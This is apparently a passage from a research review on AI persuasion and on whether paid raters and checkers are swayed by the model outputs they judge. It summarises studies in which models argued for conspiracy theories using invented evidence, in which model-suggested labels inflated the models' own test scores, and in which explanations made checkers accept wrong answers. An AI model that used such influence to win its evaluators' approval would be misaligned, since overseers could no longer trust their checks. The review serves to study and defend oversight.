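A chatbot that tries to persuade someone is less subtle than a writing assistant. In the largest set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model for about nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

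*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments on elections by Lin and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compare chatbots with human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeats the comparison with newer models.

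| Experiments | Subject | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 707 political issues | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 10 UK policies | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | 2–3 points on a 100-point scale | About a third remained after a month |
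| Chen and colleagues (2025) | College tuition for illegal immigrants | About 13 more supporters per 100 people | About 5 more after five weeks |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | College tuition and the minimum wage | 12–19 more people per 100 took the chatbot's side, depending on the model | Not measured |

The effects in the last two rows are not comparable with the others because they measure how many people crossed into agreement with the chatbot. This includes people who moved from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" but not those who moved from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree".

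Lin and colleagues found the smallest effect on support for presidential candidates, probably because most Americans already had firm opinions about Harris and Trump. The effect reached double digits when the team tested opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. If opinions on unfamiliar questions are easier to change, raters may be especially persuadable when an output raises an issue they have never thought about.

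These experiments mostly involved conversations, whereas a rater often reads just one argument. Three studies that compared the two suggest that a single message has much of the effect of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, which implies that the message alone shifted opinions by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects, of 2.5 to 4 points, and no evidence that interaction or tailoring worked better than one generic message. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) also found no difference between chatting and reading, but had only 50 people in each condition.

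Chatbots can also influence what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. A chatbot that argued for donating raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

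### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In both of Hackenburg's studies, the best predictor of a chatbot's persuasiveness was how many checkable claims it made. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

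In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this idea by limiting the chatbot's messages to roughly the length and speed of a human debater's. The chatbot normally replied almost instantly, with messages of about 294 words. Under the limit, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbot's advantage over elite debaters who had trained against it disappeared. This is good evidence that volume matters, although the limit changed the length and timing of the messages as well as the number of claims.

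Chen and colleagues (2026) reused an instruction from the 2025 experiments that told models to provide information, and found that it had no overall advantage. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 to 11 percentage points. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were also no more persuasive. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because a chatbot can make many factual claims without naming a source. But it means that telling a model to use facts won't reliably make it more persuasive.

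Training after the initial stage can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training would make it 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently alike except for their later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion, and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Giving models personal information about the participants added less than half a point on average.

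These gains often came with lower accuracy. The newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to provide information, and 78% of the time otherwise. But inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The models apparently became less accurate as they tried to make more claims, and the extra claims persuaded people whether or not they were true.

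### Are chatbots better than ordinary campaigning?

Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against treating chatbots as unusually persuasive. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college tuition reserved for state residents. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. On a five-point scale, the chatbot shifted opinions by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI system or as a human.

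The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were tuition fees, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot won over no more people than the advertisements, and on the full five-point scale it did slightly worse.

Later models did better. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short video. They also shifted opinions on the minimum wage more than the advertisement did, though the advertisement's figure came from the previous study. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders a better chance, with live text conversations, time to prepare and cash prizes. Elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots shifted them by 4.6 points more. The 2025 result fairly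 described the models of its time but no longer holds for current ones.

Even the earlier result is little reassurance about raters, because it shows only that chatbots were no more persuasive than advertisements, which were effective when people had to watch them. Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the main obstacle for political chatbots is getting people to talk to them. When they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to use it, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. Developers don't face this obstacle with raters, because they pay raters to read what the model wrote.

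### Which studies measured awareness?

The 2023 co-writing experiment and the two by Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured both persuasion and awareness. The interviews in *Reactive Writers* explored awareness in more depth but did not measure how much opinions changed. The chatbot studies in the table measured persuasion but did not report whether participants thought the conversation had changed their minds.

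Many of those participants probably did notice. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had them rate the same policy before and after a conversation of about 14 minutes, and someone whose rating rose from 40 to 55 in that time would almost certainly notice. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments even knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The chatbot studies show how far model-written arguments can move political opinions, but the evidence that this can happen unnoticed comes mainly from the co-writing experiments, where the shifts were smaller.

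Maier and colleagues' donation experiment showed that a chatbot's influence can be hard to predict from how convincing it seems. Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for assessing the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly from people's impressions of its messages. They cite earlier research in which people's impressions of messages rarely matched the messages' effects on opinion.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Many participants apparently trusted false claims, like the evaluator in Wen and colleagues' experiment who trusted fabricated statistics.

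## Do people really fail to notice, and is being persuaded a mistake?

People seem to miss some of the influence arguments have on them, but the figures usually quoted for this are weaker evidence than they look. Being persuaded isn't a mistake in itself. The worry is that a text might persuade people just as well when its conclusion is false, and recent experiments on conspiracy theories suggest this often happens.

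### The arithmetic of the 80% figure

In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without advice. This sounds like widespread denial, because ChatGPT's advice had created a 38-point gap in approval of pushing the stranger.

If advice for the sacrifice moves a share *a* of its readers and advice against it moves a share *b* of its readers, the gap is *a* + *b*. Each person read only one kind of advice, so the average share moved is half the gap, or 19% here.

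The 20% of participants who reported a change could therefore account for any gap of up to 40 points, so on this evidence alone, everyone could have reported accurately. But the 19% is only a minimum, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

The experiment had no group without advice, so we don't know *a* and *b* separately. In Ikeda's Japanese data, 22.5% of people approved of pushing the stranger when nobody advised them. If the American participants started from a similar level, advice against pushing changed almost no verdicts, while advice in favour changed nearly 40% of them. An overall admission rate of 20% could then hide a lot of denial among the people advised to push. This is speculative because Ikeda's figure comes from another country, and even within that study the people without advice came from a separate survey three weeks earlier.

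The stronger evidence comes from the verdicts people said they would have given without advice. If 20 of every 100 people in each group had correctly undone the effect of ChatGPT's advice, approval of pushing would have fallen from 63% to 43% in one group and risen from 25% to 45% in the other. That would have eliminated the gap between the groups, but the actual gap did not detectably shrink.

It is strange that the gap stayed the same. That could happen only if very few people in these two groups admitted to a change, or if about as many said the advice had pushed them away from its recommendation as said it had pulled them towards it. Some people may really react against a chatbot, but others probably misread the question or answered carelessly. The groups were also small, averaging about 96 people each, so the test could have missed a moderate reduction. When the same text came from a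 "moral advisor", the gap in the bridge dilemma shrank but did not disappear, so people could apparently discount some of a human adviser's influence.

### People left out of the analysis

The attention check that excluded most participants from the analysis could also make people look unaware of the advice's influence even if everyone knew how it had affected them. Suppose people remember advice better when they already agree with it. The check would then keep more people who had always approved of pushing in the group advised to push, and more who had always opposed it in the other group. The two groups' answers would differ even if everyone said truthfully what they would have thought without advice.

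This tendency would have to be strong to explain the whole difference between the groups. Suppose people who already agreed with their advice passed the check *k* times as often as people who disagreed. The odds of approval would then be *k* times too high in the group advised in favor and *k* times too low in the group advised against, so the ratio between the two groups' odds would be *k*². In the bridge dilemma that ratio is (63/37) / (25/75), or about 5.1, so *k* would have to be about 2.3. It seems unlikely that agreeing with a recommendation more than doubled people's chance of remembering it a few minutes later.

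A weaker tendency could still explain part of the difference. If *k* were 1.2 and half of all people approved to begin with, the rule would create a gap of about 9 points without any influence. The hypothetical verdicts of all 1,851 participants would show how much this matters.

### Weaker signs of unawareness

Other studies base their claims about awareness on less direct measures. Teng and colleagues relied on participants' ratings, which showed that they found a persuasive chatbot about as convincing as one that made small talk. But a participant could know that their view of nepotism had changed and still give both chatbots the same rating.

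Most people in the co-writing experiments called their assistant's slanted suggestions balanced, but this doesn't show whether they noticed the suggestions' effect on them. They may also have thought the suggestions were balanced because they had come to agree with them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that such ratings can be nearly useless even for detecting slant. They instructed a language model to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. Both versions shifted beliefs by more than 12 points out of 100, yet participants rated both near the middle of a scale from "unbiased" to "biased".

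Most people denied that the writing assistant had changed their thinking, which is more relevant, but the trolley arithmetic applies here too. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found an average shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. If a quarter of users had moved by two points and nobody else had moved, the average would be about the same, and three quarters of users could truthfully deny any influence. Better evidence is the 2023 finding that using an assistant also shifted people's reports of what they had thought *before* the task. As with the hypothetical trolley verdicts, people tried to set an influence aside and apparently failed.

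Participants may also adjust their answers to please the researchers or to save face. Someone who guesses that the researchers expect people to follow advice might follow it to be helpful, then say truthfully that it didn't change what they think. Someone else might know that the advice swayed them but not want to admit it right after giving a moral verdict. Both make people look less self-aware than they are, because obliging answers exaggerate the advice's influence and face-saving answers hide it. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that obliging answers are not a serious problem in online experiments, but face-saving is harder to rule out.

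### Explaining one's own judgment

Psychologists have doubted this kind of self-report for decades. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people explain a judgment, they work out what would plausibly cause it and report that, rather than remembering how they reached it.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

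People can also report influences that never occurred. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students whose version left it out predicted much the same effect, which suggests that both groups relied on a general idea of what makes a scene moving.

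Nisbett and Wilson also compared how many people reported an influence with how many were actually influenced, which the trolley experiment did not do. They had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", then gave them tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tests, seeing the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the target answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The researchers used students who had not seen the pair to estimate how many people the words had influenced. The number who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244% of that estimate. Even when the total number of admissions looks about right, as it may in the trolley experiment, the people who admit to an influence may not be the ones who experienced it.

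These studies have limitations. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Critics objected that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and that some of the related research used inappropriate statistical tests. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 more recent studies, found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make judgments, but that their understanding can be inaccurate or incomplete.

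Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will report an influence correctly when it is noticeable and seems a plausible cause of their decision. An argument on a screen meets both conditions, so a reader should be more likely to notice its effect than a shopper is to notice the effect of an item's position. The theory predicts less accurate reports when the real cause is something people consider unimportant, such as the mere fact that a model recommended an answer. A rater who finds the model's argument weak might overlook the recommendation's effect and conclude that nothing influenced them.

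### Underestimating a biased algorithm

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a pattern that fits this theory. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. After each estimate, participants saw the answer of an algorithm that the researchers described as an AI system. One algorithm was always correct, one overstated the percentage by an average of 25 points, and one made errors in both directions.

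When participants worked with the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. When they worked with the biased one, their estimates drifted about two points to the right. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they could not have just copied it. At the end, they rated how much each algorithm had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about a point higher, although the researchers calculated that both had influenced them equally. Participants may have assumed that they had learned more from the trustworthy algorithm.

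The result is weaker than the paper's statement that participants "were unaware of the strong effect" of the biased algorithm. Participants rated its influence lower than the accurate algorithm's, but they did not deny being influenced, and a seven-point scale can't show whether a rating is too low in absolute terms. The claim that the two algorithms had equal influence also requires comparing a gain in accuracy with a gain in bias, which Glickman and Sharot did in two ways. One compared each effect with the participant's starting level, but its margin of error was too wide to establish equality. The other standardised each person's results across the three algorithms, which is more precise but mostly reflects which algorithm affected that person most.

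Another of their experiments suggests this kind of influence can build up. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, alongside an AI system that labeled too many sets "sad". Participants' own first answers went from 49.9% "sad" beforehand to 61.4% in the last of six rounds. A rater who judges hundreds of outputs from the same model might drift similarly, although neither task involved written arguments.

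### Remembering an earlier opinion

People also misremember what they used to think, which can hide a change of mind even from someone trying to be honest. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so changed their opinions, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

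Goethals and Reckman found a more dramatic version in 1973, also described by Nisbett and Wilson. They put high school students who agreed about busing (transporting children between schools to integrate them racially) into groups of three. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. They then recalled having opposed it all along, and no student said the discussion had changed their position. The researchers had reminded the students that they still had the original answers and would check them, so face-saving is an unlikely explanation. The argument was also easy to notice, which is a reason to be less optimistic than the discussion above suggests.

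Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, studied belief change after reading rather than discussion. They recruited 128 students with firm beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, each student read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words, reported their current belief and tried to recall their original answer. Students were more likely to change their beliefs if the text contradicted those beliefs, and their recollections were biased towards their current beliefs.

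Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, concludes that people tend to underestimate how much a convincing article has swayed them. The students may instead have forgotten an answer from weeks before and assumed it matched their current belief. But they had read the text in the same session, so anyone who noticed it changing their mind could have worked out roughly where they started.

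Asking people whether they have changed their minds is a poor test because, as Wolfe and Williams point out, they can answer correctly only if they remember their earlier view. This problem matters more for someone whose opinion of a model develops over months than for a rater who sees each output once and has no earlier view to forget.

### Seeing influence in other people

People are often more willing to believe that a message influences others than that it influences them. Communication researchers call this the third-person effect. Participants in the trolley experiment, for example, thought the advice had swayed others more than themselves. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson report that when the psychologist Elliot Aronson explained the theory behind an experiment to its participants, they typically found it plausible and thought that many participants had probably reasoned that way, but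 that they themselves had not.

People can't all be harder to sway than one another, so some must be wrong, but their error could be in how they see others. Costello and colleagues cite the 1983 paper on the third-person effect when they argue that people are less gullible than is widely assumed. In the trolley experiment, participants may have judged themselves roughly correctly and overestimated how easily others are swayed.

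People don't always recognise when others are influenced either. Studies by Latané and Darley, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. The researchers described the experiments to new participants, who predicted that the presence of other bystanders would not affect whether they or anyone else helped.

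### When is persuasion a mistake?

Even if people don't notice some of the influence on them, that influence may be harmless. People often change their minds for good reasons and forget where the reasons came from. In Glickman and Sharot's study, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgments. A rater who is persuaded of the right answer by a sound argument has done well, even if they can't explain what persuaded them.

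By contrast, Krügel and colleagues conclude from their experiment that ChatGPT "corrupts" its users' moral judgment, because its advice contradicted itself. Two groups that move in opposite directions can't both be moving towards the truth, but that doesn't mean any individual reasoned badly. A reader can reasonably give weight to a consideration they hadn't thought of, and so can someone who reads the opposite argument. Both should also allow for having heard only one side, but a reader who believes they would have reached the same verdict anyway has no reason to do so.

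Bayes' rule shows how much a recommendation should count:

new odds = old odds × P(the model argues for the claim if it is true) / P(the model argues for the claim if it is false).

Suppose a model argues for the correct side 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is then 4, and a reader who began at even odds should become 80% confident from the recommendation alone. If the model would argue for the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1, and the reader should change their confidence only because of content they can check, not because a fluent argument exists.

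Deferring to a reliable model is therefore sensible for someone who just wants the right answer. It doesn't help a developer who is paying for an independent check, because a verdict that merely repeats the model's answer adds no information about whether that answer is correct.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Experiments can test whether models are more persuasive when they are right. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The model had argued only against the theories, so it was unclear whether people were responding to the evidence or whether the model could have promoted the theories just as well.

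The 2026 study tested arguments for and against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or against it. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the "told to be truthful" version. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

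| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When allowed to lie, most of the models moved people towards a probably false belief roughly as far as they moved others away from one. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. The experiments had no group without a persuasive conversation, but participants were randomly assigned to a side, so regression to the mean can't explain why the groups moved in opposite directions.

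Truth had some advantage in persuading people. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies, without detectably weakening its arguments against them. This was partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, but even when it did, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard version.

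However, a model can mislead people without saying anything false, by picking out suggestive facts and omitting the context that would explain them. In the quarter of conversations where the standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, arguing for the theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points. A rater could therefore check every sentence of an argument, find no errors, and still accept a false conclusion.

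Participants' impressions did not reliably indicate which side was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and said they had learned more from them. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side, the overall ratings favoured the model that argued against the theories. Costello and colleagues emphasise the earlier result in their discussion, but the two results together suggest that these impressions vary with the model and the setting.

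People were more careful about what they would say in public. The researchers asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 points after participants heard the case against it. It rose by 4 to 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude, Gemini or Grok, but none of these increases was statistically significant. It is unclear whether a rater's verdict is more like a public post or a private belief, since raters record their judgments but rarely have to defend them.

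The false beliefs were also reversible. After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the model had probably misled them, and in a second conversation a model rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came from a persuasive model too, so it may partly show that people were as easy to persuade the second time as the first. It also required someone to know already that the argument was misleading, which is often what developers hire raters to find out.

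## Are paid raters and checkers influenced by the outputs they judge?

Model outputs influence the people paid to judge them. Raters who see a model's suggested labels adopt most of them, and people who read a model's explanation often become more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it's correct. Expertise reduces this influence but doesn't reliably remove it. We know much less about whether raters notice the influence, because few researchers have asked them.

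### Raters who see a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran the experiment closest to ordinary rating work. They hired 410 online workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from recorded community conversations. In the main set, New Yorkers talked about vaccines and getting through the COVID-19 pandemic. The annotators chose which of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism", fitted each quote. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

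One group worked unaided. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a line of text under the quote, as the same line with a note that it came from AI, or as highlights already placed on the answer options.

When annotators worked unaided, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested had majority support, compared with 81–87%, depending on the format, when annotators had seen the suggestions. The share chosen by all five annotators also rose, from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Disclosure offered little protection, since overlap with GPT-4's labels stayed above 80% even when annotators knew that the suggestions came from AI.

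The annotators don't seem to have been careless. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, although part of the extra time went to a question about the suggestions' quality. Annotators with suggestions failed comprehension checks no more often than those without.

People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. This could make the influence harder to catch, because a developer who sends only low-confidence labels for a second check would send fewer of the labels the model had influenced.

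The experiment doesn't show that the influence went unnoticed. Schroeder and colleagues asked annotators whether the suggestions were helpful and accurate, but not whether the suggestions had changed their labels. Annotators who called the suggestions helpful presumably knew they were using them, but they may not have known how much the suggestions changed their labels.

### A test that the model helped to mark

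Developers use human labels as an answer key for both training and testing models. If the people who wrote the key had seen a model's answers, that model will score better on the test.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's labels that the model found. F1 is

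2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model applies the label "Incentives" to ten quotes. Unaided raters also apply it to ten, but only five of those match the model's. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5. A new group of raters sees the model's suggestions and chooses ten quotes, eight of which match the model's. F1 rises to 0.8, although the model's answers have not changed.

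In the real experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was .47 when scored against labels from unaided annotators and .79 when scored against the labels it had influenced. For one label, about trust in community organisations, the score rose from .28 to .82. The labels also gave a different picture of the community. Unaided annotators found 4 quotes in which people based their decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

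The suggestions may have improved the labels, because unaided raters overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their writers, the original annotators rarely applied a wrong label but often missed about half of the right ones. The model caught some of those they missed. (An expert studying the model's errors decided which labels were right, so that answer key may lean towards the model too.) GPT-4 may therefore have deserved a better score than .47.

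But we can't conclude from the .79 that it did. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama, Meta's open model. Llama's labels differed considerably from GPT-4's, with an F1 of .62 between them. Yet Llama's score against the labels it had influenced was also .79, up from .44. We would expect these matching scores if annotators were accepting whatever plausible labels they saw.

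### Better judgment or readier acceptance?

People may agree with a model more because they have become better at recognising when it is right, or because they have become more willing to accept anything it produces. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers detect faint signals, separates these explanations. It uses the hit rate *H*, the share of right outputs that a judge accepts, and the false positive rate *F*, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

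*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

- Discriminability: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a *d′* of 0. The lower a judge's *c*, the more readily the judge accepts outputs.

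Suppose a rater judges 100 right and 100 wrong outputs. Without explanations, the rater accepts 80 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the rater accepts 90 of the right ones and 58 of the wrong ones.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1 | −0.29 |
| With explanations | 90% | 58% | 1.28 − 0.20 ≈ 1.1 | −0.74 |

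The explanations have left the rater no better at telling right from wrong, only much readier to say "correct".

Overall accuracy can hide this. In the example, it falls from 70% to 66%. But if 90% of the outputs had been right, the same change would have raised accuracy from 78% to 85%, because most of the additional outputs the rater accepted would have been right. The rater would still have caught only 42% of the errors, down from 60%. As models improve, a developer who tracks only raters' accuracy could see it rise while a larger share of the remaining errors gets through.

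### Three experiments with explanations

Three experiments from 2026 varied what people saw when they checked a model's answers.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people a table of details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made 30% of the details wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation from a language model.

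Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted judges who could follow an explanation but not verify the answer. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict. One group of about 25 people saw only the answer. Four other groups of similar size saw the answer with either R1's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

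In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people claims from fact-checking websites and an AI system's verdict on each. The verdicts were wrong half the time. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents, and some people also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty about it. Everyone then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

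The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates. For Irons and colleagues, those rates are themselves calculated from each group's accuracy and overall acceptance.

| Experiment | What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
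| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Irons and colleagues | Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
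| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence, explanation of verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence, explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

### When the explanation replaces the source

Irons and colleagues found that reading a model's explanation made people much more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but had little effect on how well they could tell the two apart. Their overall accuracy was 81%, against 86% for people with the full article. That difference was not statistically significant, but those who read the explanation were clearly worse at catching errors.

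Average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups, so people who missed more than half of the errors felt about as sure as people who missed a quarter. Nobody asked them whether they had been influenced, but their confidence suggests they didn't notice how much they were missing.

The effect was probably larger because participants expected an independent check. The researchers told them that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but had instructed that model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants couldn't open the article to check for themselves. A rater who knows that the explanation comes from the model under test has more reason to be suspicious.

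The three paragraphs worked much better. People who had them took 33 seconds per answer rather than 46, and they were slightly stricter than people with the full article. They may have been too strict, since they rejected 16% of the correct answers. On answers that summarised or listed several points, people were most accurate with the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs can leave out something important.

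### Showing both sides

Palod and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation, compared with 44% for a one-sided argument, 42% for the reasoning trace and 41% for both sides. People also told right answers from wrong ones about as well with the trace as with both sides. The main advantage of showing both sides was that it didn't make people readier to accept answers, so they accepted fewer wrong ones.

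Even this is uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Each *d′* therefore has a margin of error of about ±0.35, and chance could explain most of the differences in the table.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

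### Explanations alongside the evidence

Warren and colleagues found no sign that explanations increased over-reliance. People in the three groups followed wrong verdicts 32–39% of the time, and the differences were not statistically significant. Discriminability was almost identical across the groups.

The explanations did change how people worked. People opened all of the evidence documents 83% of the time without an explanation, but 55–57% of the time with one. Some evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for reading the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, but the experiment was too small to detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. People also had up to five minutes per claim and could choose "do more research" if unsure, whereas a rater usually has to give a verdict.

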